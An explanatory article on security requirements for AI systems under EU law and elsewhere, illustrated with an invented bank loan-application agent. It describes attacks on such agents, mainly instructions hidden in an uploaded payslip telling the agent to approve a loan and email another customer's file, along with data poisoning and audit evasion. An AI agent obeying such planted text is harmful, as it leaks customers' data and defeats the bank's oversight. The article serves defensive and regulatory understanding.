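# Security requirements for AI systems: robustness, reproducibility, compartmentalised architecture and tamper-resistant logs

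## What is an AI system asked to withstand?

Security requirements for AI systems are rules and recommendations on how these systems should withstand errors, attacks and tampering, and on what evidence should remain when something goes wrong. Some are binding law, but many are standards or official guidance that organisations need not follow. The main ones concern robustness (the ability to keep working acceptably despite errors, faults and unusual inputs) and reproducibility (getting the same result from the same input, model version and settings). Others concern compartments, which divide a system so that an intruder who controls one part does not control the rest, and tamper-resistant logs, which are automatic, time-ordered records of what the system did.

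### The White Paper of 2020 and the guidelines behind it

In the EU, these ideas entered a plan for legislation with the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (19 February 2020). The Commission, the EU's executive, was considering whether AI needed its own law and sought public comment on the options. The paper suggested, under the heading "Robustness and accuracy", that systems be robust and accurate throughout their life, or at least correctly report how accurate they are. They should handle errors and inconsistencies and produce reproducible outcomes. They should also withstand both "overt attacks" and subtler attempts to manipulate the data or algorithms, with mitigating measures taken when such attacks happen.

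None of this was binding, and the Commission meant it only for high-risk uses. An application would normally count as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were expected and the particular use was also likely to produce them. A hospital's appointment system would not qualify, even though healthcare was one of the Commission's examples of such a sector. Banking was not among those examples, but the AI Act, the law that followed in 2024, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

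Under a separate heading, the European Commission proposed that developers keep accurate records of the data they used to train and test a system, documentation of how they built it, and in some cases the data sets themselves, so that an authority could trace a questionable decision back and verify it. These records cover how a system was developed and are not a running log of what it does in use. The Commission did not ask in these proposals for the records to be protected against alteration or for systems to be compartmentalised. The clause on mitigating measures comes closest to the idea of containing a breach.

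Much of the list comes from earlier ethics guidelines by the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in June 2018. Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts that the Commission asked the group for these guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. A first draft of the guidelines drew more than 500 comments, and the final text came out on 8 April 2019. It contains seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which the European Commission summarises on its page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Under "technical robustness and safety", systems need to be resilient and secure, have a fallback plan, and be "accurate, reliable and reproducible". Traceability is part of the transparency requirement, and auditability is part of accountability.

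In its White Paper, the European Commission repeated all seven of the guidelines' requirements and said that its own list took the guidelines into account. It added the prospect of legal force because feedback from more than 350 organisations that had tried out the guidelines' checklist showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The White Paper's list has only one line on reproducibility, which does not specify whether "the same outcome" means identical to the last digit or close enough.

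### Models, systems and the moment of attack

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a neural network and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. An AI system is the model plus everything around it, including software, data stores, interfaces and logging. An agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. The distinction between model and system matters for security because the model can be sound while the rest of the system is badly protected, or vice versa.

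Attackers can also act at more than one stage of a model's life. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), divides that life into training and deployment, when the finished model handles new data. During training, an attacker might control some of the data or their labels, the model's parameters, or the code of the learning algorithm. During deployment, an attacker may only be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs, but that can be enough for an attack. A bank that buys a pre-trained model inherits any tampering that happened during training at the supplier, which is why NIST links growing reliance on such models to growing exposure.

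Some of these weaknesses have no close equivalent in conventional software. In its consultation on the *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, the UK government gave data poisoning (manipulating the data a model learns from or retrieves) and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the system will read) as reasons for a code specific to AI. AI systems are also still vulnerable to older attacks that require no knowledge of machine learning, such as stealing an administrator's password.

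### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security engineers usually group requirements under three properties, and *Security and Privacy*, teaching material from a Carnegie Mellon course on machine learning, applies the same scheme to AI. Confidentiality means only authorised people can access sensitive data. Integrity means data and results are correct and nobody has changed them without authority. Availability means the service works when its users need it. NIST classifies attacks on AI by the same properties but uses the term "privacy" instead of "confidentiality".

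Membership inference is an attack on confidentiality particular to machine learning. The attacker queries a model and works out from its answers whether a given person's record was in the training data. If a bank trained the model only on customers who had defaulted, confirming that someone's record was included would expose them as having defaulted.

The standard threat to integrity is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model makes an error. NIST cites alterations that caused vision models to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

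Availability attacks include the energy-latency attack, in which the attacker sends inputs that increase the computation a model needs, which slows it down for other users. The attacker needs only access to the model's ordinary input channel.

A single technique can damage more than one property. NIST's index for generative AI lists indirect prompt injection under all three properties, since hidden instructions can make a system leak data, give a wrong answer or stop being useful. It therefore helps to distinguish an attack's method from the harm it does. A defence against hidden instructions may protect several properties at once, while encrypting stored customer data protects one property and may do nothing about the hidden instructions.

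### Accidents, open attacks and quiet ones

AI systems can also fail without an attacker. NIST's taxonomy excludes these failures, including inaccuracy, because the research it surveys concerns adversaries. *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), a report from the Commission's research centre, covers both kinds of failure and uses "reliability" for a model's capacity to avoid them, whether the cause is an unusual case or someone's bad intentions.

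Accidental failures and failures caused by an attacker need different tests. Suppose a program misreads one payslip in a thousand. If the errors are accidents, a bank can estimate the rate from a representative sample, and it should expect about ten mistakes among 10,000 applicants. But a fraudster who finds out which layout triggers the misreading can use that layout every time. The measured accuracy of 99.9% still holds for ordinary applicants, but it is of very little use for predicting how often the program will misread the fraudster's payslips.

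*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much attackers gain from being able to choose among techniques. The researchers built 31 simulated financial workplaces with working databases, planted 107 weaknesses modelled on real regulatory violations, and tried eight attack techniques on each weakness. An attack counted as a success only if it produced a forbidden change or disclosure, not if the agent merely wrote something it shouldn't have. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, 7.4% of attempts succeeded, but about 21% of the weaknesses could be exploited with at least one of the eight techniques. For Qwen3-Max, the weakest of the ten models, the figures were 50% and 86%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages are out of date, but the gap between the two measures would remain wherever attackers can try again with a different technique.

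The White Paper distinguishes overt attacks from subtler manipulation, but the European Commission defined neither term. A reasonable reading is that they differ in whether the people who run the system would notice. When someone floods a service with requests until it stops answering, the staff know within minutes that something is wrong, even if they do not yet know what. Subtler manipulation leaves the system appearing to work normally. In a targeted poisoning attack, for example, the attacker changes training data so that the model errs only on a few chosen cases. A routine accuracy test will probably contain none of those cases, so the model will pass.

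### A bank's loan assistant

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle loan applications. The agent reads the documents an applicant uploads, queries the bank's customer records, calls a separate scoring model to estimate the risk of default, drafts a decision, and emails the applicant.

The assistant is invented, but its functions are common in banks. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reported that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI, for uses including credit scoring, document summaries and customer support. According to the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), virtually all the banks under its supervision used AI by November 2026, for purposes including credit assessment and document analysis, and 85% used generative AI. Most banks have not combined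 all of these functions in one agent. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, as saying that most current uses involve limited autonomy. The agents she described as gaining discretion work in areas such as trading, not lending.

Each part of the assistant offers an attacker something different.

| Part of the assistant | One way to attack it | Property at stake |
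|---|---|---|
| Document reader | An applicant hides instructions in a payslip, in white text on a white page | Integrity |
| Customer-record query | An applicant talks the assistant into looking up someone else's file | Confidentiality |
| Scoring model | An insider plants false repayment histories in the data before training | Integrity |
| Decision draft | An applicant adds a note, supposedly from a branch manager, that grants an exception | Integrity |
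| Email | An attacker uses hidden instructions to have a customer's file sent to an outside address | Confidentiality |

An attacker could also target availability through the document reader, by submitting a few hundred applications of a thousand pages each. Some attacks do not depend on anything specific to AI. *FinHarness* (2026), which uses the same simulated workplaces, includes document fabrication among its attack families, along with parameter injection, in which the attacker slips a chosen value into the fields that an agent passes to a tool. Forged payslips fooled human clerks long before there were language models, but an agent that reads one may also have credentials for the mail server, which a clerk usually does not.

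In the seven credit and lending workplaces that Yang and colleagues built, between 2.7% and 41.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. All eight of their techniques work through text addressed to the agent, so the figures are relevant to the document reader and the decision draft but don't measure how a poisoned scoring model would perform. The ECB warned that the most advanced AI models let attackers find and exploit weaknesses in IT systems more quickly and cheaply, and it required every bank it supervises to submit a response plan by the end of October 2026.

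### What each requirement contributes

Suppose the hidden text in the payslip is an instruction for the assistant to approve the loan and email another customer's file to the fraudster.

Robustness reduces the chance that this attack works. The bank can choose a model that follows such text less often, or screen documents before the model reads them, but it cannot be sure that the attack will never succeed. NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may show that they do not. The other requirements would matter much less if robustness were a solved problem.

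Compartments limit the damage when the hidden text does take effect, even if they make the model no less likely to follow it. If the part that reads documents cannot access the mail system, and a query returns only the applicant's file, the fraudster may get an undeserved loan but not somebody else's data.

Reproducibility helps auditors check whether an attack changed a decision, though it does not prevent the attack. An auditor who suspects the payslip can run the application again under the same conditions, then remove the hidden line and rerun it. If the decision changes, the line is the likely cause. The comparison fails if the assistant gives different answers to identical applications, because the auditor cannot tell the effect of the hidden line from ordinary variation. It also fails if nobody kept the payslip or recorded the model version, so reproducibility depends in practice on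 records.

Logs make it possible to find out what happened when a customer whose file leaked complains, sometimes months later. In 2020 the European Commission worried that people harmed by an AI system may have no effective access to the evidence they need in court. A log showing which document the assistant opened, which record it fetched and where the email went would supply much of that evidence, provided the intruder could not edit the entries. Fraudsters have an obvious interest in editing them. Yang and colleagues found that 7% of the weaknesses in their simulated workplaces concerned audit evasion, the hiding of a violation from logging or monitoring.

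## What does EU law require, and who checks it?

Article 15 of the AI Act makes most of the White Paper's list binding for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page of its AI Act service desk, gives the full text and a summary that has no legal force. The duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name. A deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, has separate and lighter duties. A bank that builds and uses its own loan assistant is both provider and deployer. The assistant would count as high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply, and most of the technical standards meant to spell them out are unfinished.

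### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical levels. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must work with organisations such as metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

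Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. For the loan assistant, this could mean sending applications to a human clerk whenever the scoring model stops responding.

The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce feedback loops as far as possible. Suppose the bank's scoring model retrains every month on how its borrowers repaid. Rejected applicants don't get a loan, so the model gets no evidence that they would have repaid, and an early mistake about one group can persist for years.

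Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. For weaknesses specific to AI, the provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components that others build on), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The list does not name indirect prompt injection, but hidden text in a payslip is an input designed to make the model err, so it plausibly counts as an adversarial example. It is less clear whether a bank employee who plants false repayment histories is an "unauthorised third party".

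The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. If the threat is poisoned repayment data, the bank could prevent it by restricting who can add records, and detect it by looking for unusual batches. It could respond by suspending the model, and resolve the problem by deleting the false records and retraining. To control for such attacks, it might cap the loans that the model can approve without a human, so that an undetected attack costs less.

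Logs have their own provisions in Articles 12, 19 and 26, and the reporting of serious incidents is in Article 73.

### What happened to reproducibility

Most of the White Paper's ideas are recognisable in Article 15. Paragraph 1 covers accuracy throughout a system's life, paragraph 3 covers correct reporting of that accuracy, and paragraph 4 covers the handling of errors. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and the measures to mitigate them, where the word "control" is the closest the article comes to requiring compartments.

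Reproducibility does not appear by name. The closest phrase is the duty to "perform consistently", but this refers to levels of performance, not individual results. A loan assistant that decides 90% of applications correctly in both January and June has performed consistently in accuracy, even if it approves an application on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday.

"Robustness" also has a narrower meaning in the Act than in the White Paper, which listed resistance to attacks under "robustness and accuracy". According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to move resistance to attacks to cybersecurity. In the Act, robustness therefore concerns unintentional causes and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. Machine-learning researchers call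 resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", but the Act's rules on adversarial examples are in the paragraph on cybersecurity.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, those with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. Its recitals attribute the postponement to the late preparation of standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems. *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an overview by the law firm Cooley, puts the deferral at 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for those in regulated products.

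| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

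Some systems will be exempt for longer because Article 111(2) contains a grace period for those already on the market. The Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. In general, the Act covers such a system only once its design changes significantly. A bank that launches its loan assistant in November 2027 without significantly changing its design afterwards may therefore stay outside Article 15, although few banks would want to leave a language-model agent unchanged for long.

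The Omnibus also narrowed the group of products affected. An AI system now counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, which excludes functions that serve convenience or efficiency. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Omnibus also moved machinery into a part of the Act's annexes for products that sectoral law governs. Article 15 does not apply directly to products in that part.

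### How a standard gives the law content

EU product law often states what a product must achieve and leaves the details to standards. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, whose committees draft it and whose national members comment and vote. If the Commission accepts the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Providers don't have to follow it, but those who do are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Everyone else must show compliance another way. Nolte and colleagues point out that, under Article 42(2), a certificate issued under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can also give a similar presumption for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it.

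The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip its formal vote if the enquiry, the stage at which national members and the public comment, went well. They called this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version, so a first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

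By October 2026, only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, was a harmonised standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October, nearly a year after the standard's enquiry began on 30 October 2025 (CEN, *prEN 18286*, 2025).

The draft most relevant to Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026 (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026), and the German comment period ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body. The European Parliament's briefing of 21 October still listed it as under development. If it moves at the pace of EN 18286, it would reach the Official Journal around April 2027, about seven months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems.

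The robustness standard, part of the prEN 18229 series, is much further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project and lists no draft. If a draft went to enquiry today and took as long as EN 18286, it would be ready only just before December 2027. The series' numbering also changed during 2026. An earlier plan had a single Part 2 on "Accuracy and robustness", but by July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as transparency. Accuracy and robustness have since become Parts 4 and 5.

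The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more transparently (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

### The draft cybersecurity standard

In CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18282, the provider first considers the circumstances in which the system operates, then the vulnerabilities, threats and risks. On that basis, the provider selects measures, tests them and documents the whole process.

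One relevant circumstance for the loan assistant is that strangers can upload documents to it. The vulnerability is that the model may treat text in a document as an instruction, and the threat is a fraudster who hides instructions in a payslip. The draft defines risk as a combination of an incident's likelihood and the loss or disruption it would cause. An assistant that can email customer files therefore presents a greater risk than one that can only draft a decision, even if both are equally likely to follow hidden instructions. The bank would then choose measures to match the risk, and it would have to show how they relate to the threat.

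The clause on measures closely follows Article 15(5). It has subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. CEN and CENELEC define "control" as measures to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of an attack, including by reducing its propagation, so the draft supports compartmentalisation more clearly than the law does. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, but it covers threats related to generative AI in a single subclause of about a page. This seems too little for the kind of attack that matters most for an agent reading strangers' documents.

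A separate clause on testing covers the points in a system's life that trigger a test, resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, and "red-team" exercises, in which testers act as attackers. It also has subclauses on acceptance criteria and on assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions can determine the result. A tester with the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input will mislead it, while a tester who sees only the outputs has to search by trial and error. The number of techniques a tester tries also affects the result, as Yang and colleagues showed using simulated workplaces.

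The draft treats conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and networks, as necessary but leaves it to other standards. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows fixed rules written by people. A rule-based payslip reader would ignore the hidden instruction, so that vulnerability is specific to AI, but a stolen administrator's password would still work, so that one is not.

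The test is less helpful when an attack combines both kinds of weakness. The fraudster in the loan example needs a model that follows hidden instructions and an account with permission to email any customer's file. The excessive permission would remain if the model were removed, so it looks like a conventional security problem, but the injection would do much less harm without it. A provider that treats prEN 18282 as its whole security plan could miss the excessive permission. Banks have less excuse for missing it, because another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has regulated the security of their IT systems since January 2025.

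Where one of the draft's techniques is "not reasonably attainable", providers can also use an alternative if they justify it in the technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC state that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document does not guarantee protection against every attack. Both positions are reasonable because defences age quickly, but they mean that two providers could follow the same standard and end up with quite different protection.

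### Can anyone measure "appropriate"?

Nolte and colleagues argue that several key terms in Article 15 are too vague for engineers to know what they must achieve. For example, paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter. They resolve this by reading paragraph 4 as the more specific rule. Against attacks, a system need only be "resilient", from which they infer a slightly lower standard of care, perhaps because providers have more control over their own faults than over other people's attacks. Under the Act, providers must also take account of the state of the art, and some remaining risk is acceptable, so neither paragraph demands perfection.

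"Consistent" performance is also undefined. Researchers often measure how much a result varies over time by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose one scoring model is 90%, 91% and 89% accurate over three successive months, and another is 97%, 90% and 83% accurate. Both average 90%, but the variance is about 0.7 for the first and 33 for the second. Article 15 sets no limit on how much variance is acceptable. Some variation is unavoidable, and Nolte and colleagues accept that the right limit depends on the context.

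The choice of metric gives providers even more latitude. Researchers usually measure robustness by how much a model's accuracy drops when its data is disturbed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default. On clean data, the model identifies 40 of them and wrongly flags 20 reliable borrowers, so it makes 30 mistakes and is 97% accurate. On disturbed data, it identifies only 10 defaulters and wrongly flags the same 20 reliable borrowers, so its accuracy is 94%. Accuracy has fallen by only three points, but the share of defaulters the model catches has fallen from 80% to 20%, which is a serious problem for a lender. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare its accuracy metrics but lets it choose them. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes its model look most robust.

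Nolte and colleagues also criticise paragraph 5 for using the term "model flaws", which has no established meaning in machine learning and could refer to coding errors or to any property that an attacker can exploit. They favour interpreting it as flaws that enable attacks. They add that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 and other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, also require organisational measures.

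The draft standard, prEN 18282, answers part of this criticism. It includes the process for identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities that Nolte and colleagues wanted, and it sets out separate measures for model flaws. It also covers organisational solutions, although its annex on organisational controls only recommends them. CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution is adequate, but these may bind providers only loosely, because adequacy depends on each system's circumstances and a provider may justify alternatives. The draft does not cover consistency or the measurement of robustness. Both are left to the forthcoming standards on accuracy and robustness, so the largest part of the criticism remains unanswered.

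Some of the vagueness would be hard to remove. A rule that at most 1% of attacks may succeed means little unless it also specifies which attacks, how many attempts and how skilled the attacker is, and any fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that standards struggle to keep pace with the technology, and propose no thresholds themselves.

### Self-assessment, inspectors and fines

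Nobody outside the company has to check a credit-scoring system before it goes into use. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out "internal control", which means they check their own quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, then sign a declaration that the system conforms.

Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the main exception. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. If the rules applied today, these providers would probably need a notified body because the standards are missing. Systems in regulated products go through the assessment that the law for that product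 already requires, which for many medical devices includes a notified body.

National market surveillance authorities check systems after release. For a bank's loan assistant, this would normally be the authority that supervises the bank's finances. These authorities can demand documentation, training data and, in some circumstances, source code. They can also order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The Omnibus gave the AI Office, a body within the Commission, a larger enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes.

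Much of this depends on the bank's own paperwork. An authority that asks the bank why it considered its defences "appropriate" will receive the bank's risk assessment, its choice of tests and its justification for any alternative measures. Inspectors can challenge all of it, but they will need staff who can tell a serious adversarial test from a weak one.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 may also apply to the same software. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It would cover a firm that sells scoring software for banks to install, but generally not a bank that builds a tool only for itself.

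The Cyber Resilience Act sets the conventional cybersecurity requirements that prEN 18282 leaves out. Manufacturers must protect products from unauthorised access, limit the ways an attacker can get in, reduce the impact of incidents and record relevant internal activity. They must also handle vulnerabilities after the sale. Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity shows that it achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires. This does not cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements, and the provider must still deal with threats such as data poisoning.

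Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also only starting to appear. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Security duties for the largest models

The loan assistant probably runs on a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) that the bank licenses from another company. The AI Act regulates such models separately and places the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

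Nolte and colleagues ask whether "adequate" in Article 55 means less than "appropriate" in Article 15. English dictionary definitions suggest that it might, but the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act use the same word in both places, so the difference may just be an accident of drafting. More importantly, Article 55 has no counterpart to the robustness duty in Article 15(4), so the developer of a general-purpose model does not have to make it resilient to noisy or unfamiliar data. If the bank builds a high-risk system on the model, it has to ensure that resilience itself, usually without access to the model's training data.

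The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail to Article 55 for companies that choose to sign the code. Signatories set a security goal that states which attackers they intend to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. They protect the weights of unreleased models, for instance by keeping a register of every copy, encrypting stored copies and restricting access, and they have outsiders review their security. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download. These measures mainly protect against model theft. They do little for a bank whose AI assistant reads an altered payslip, because the fraudster can submit it through the ordinary upload form.

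Commitment 8 of the Code, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

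The Commission supervises these providers, and its power to fine them began on 2 August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including their number, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security practices in response. The same newsletter summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures on computing use and evaluation results.

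## What do other governments require?

Outside the EU, few laws deal specifically with the security of AI. California, New York and South Korea put duties on developers of the largest models. China regulates more companies, but through general cybersecurity law and a technical standard that is formally optional. The UK and the US federal government rely mainly on voluntary guidance, which is much more specific about what engineers should do. A bank in London or New York could find plenty of advice on securing its loan assistant, but no AI law requires the bank to follow it.

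### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

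*California § 22757.12* (2025), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Modification could be worse for customers than theft, the more familiar danger, because someone who can alter the weights could plant a weakness in every product later built on the model.

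SB 53 sets no minimum standard for these practices. A developer that promises to encrypt its weights and have two employees approve every copy must do both, but it was free to promise less. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, which gives outsiders a point of comparison, but the law does not specify which standards to choose. Fines can reach $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category.

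Outsiders have limited means of checking whether a company keeps its promises. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, but they must justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years, under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, but it may also leave the public unable to judge the part of the framework that matters most for security.

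In the bill's findings, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged another gap. Models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, which could require further legislation.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place and to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that replaced most of the text with language modelled on California's law, and the duty to make tests repeatable does not appear to have survived. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January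 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Neither law covers the bank's loan assistant. They may cover the company that supplies the underlying model, but their security provisions, like those of the EU's code for general-purpose models, offer little protection against altered payslips.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by decree, also 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The article does not list types of attack or specify technical measures.

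Unlike the two US states, South Korea also regulates AI according to its use. Loan screening is one of the Act's "high-impact" uses, so the loan assistant would probably be covered. The bank would need a risk-management plan, human oversight, and documents showing what it did to make the system safe and reliable. A sensible plan would consider fraudsters, but unlike Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Act doesn't mention data poisoning or adversarial examples. The duties are binding, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

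Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added its first provision on AI. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and will strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. The article gives companies no new technical duties. However, the law's older provisions apply to all network operators, including those that provide AI services. Operators must guard against unauthorised access, prevent data from being leaked, stolen or tampered with, and keep network logs.

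A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets more specific security requirements for generative AI services. Providers should sample a source of training data before using it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. They should also monitor inputs for attacks, assess the supply chain for chips and software, and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. But much of the standard concerns what a model may say, including on political subjects. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a "security requirement" in this standard may not concern attackers at all.

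The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but in practice many companies can't ignore it. Under binding rules from 2023, a provider whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard sets out the criteria for that assessment. The rules exclude tools that a company does not offer to the public, such as a generative model that a bank uses only to help its own staff.

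### Rules for government systems and banks

The US has no general federal law on AI security, but federal agencies must protect their own computer systems with controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. These controls cover matters such as who may access a system and how to respond to an incident. The number required depends on whether a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Companies that sell cloud services to agencies generally have to meet the same controls.

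These rules cover an agency's AI systems because they are IT systems. For example, they require least privilege, which means each person and component gets only the access needed for their task. They also require agencies to protect audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. If a benefits agency used an assistant like the bank's, it would have to meet both requirements.

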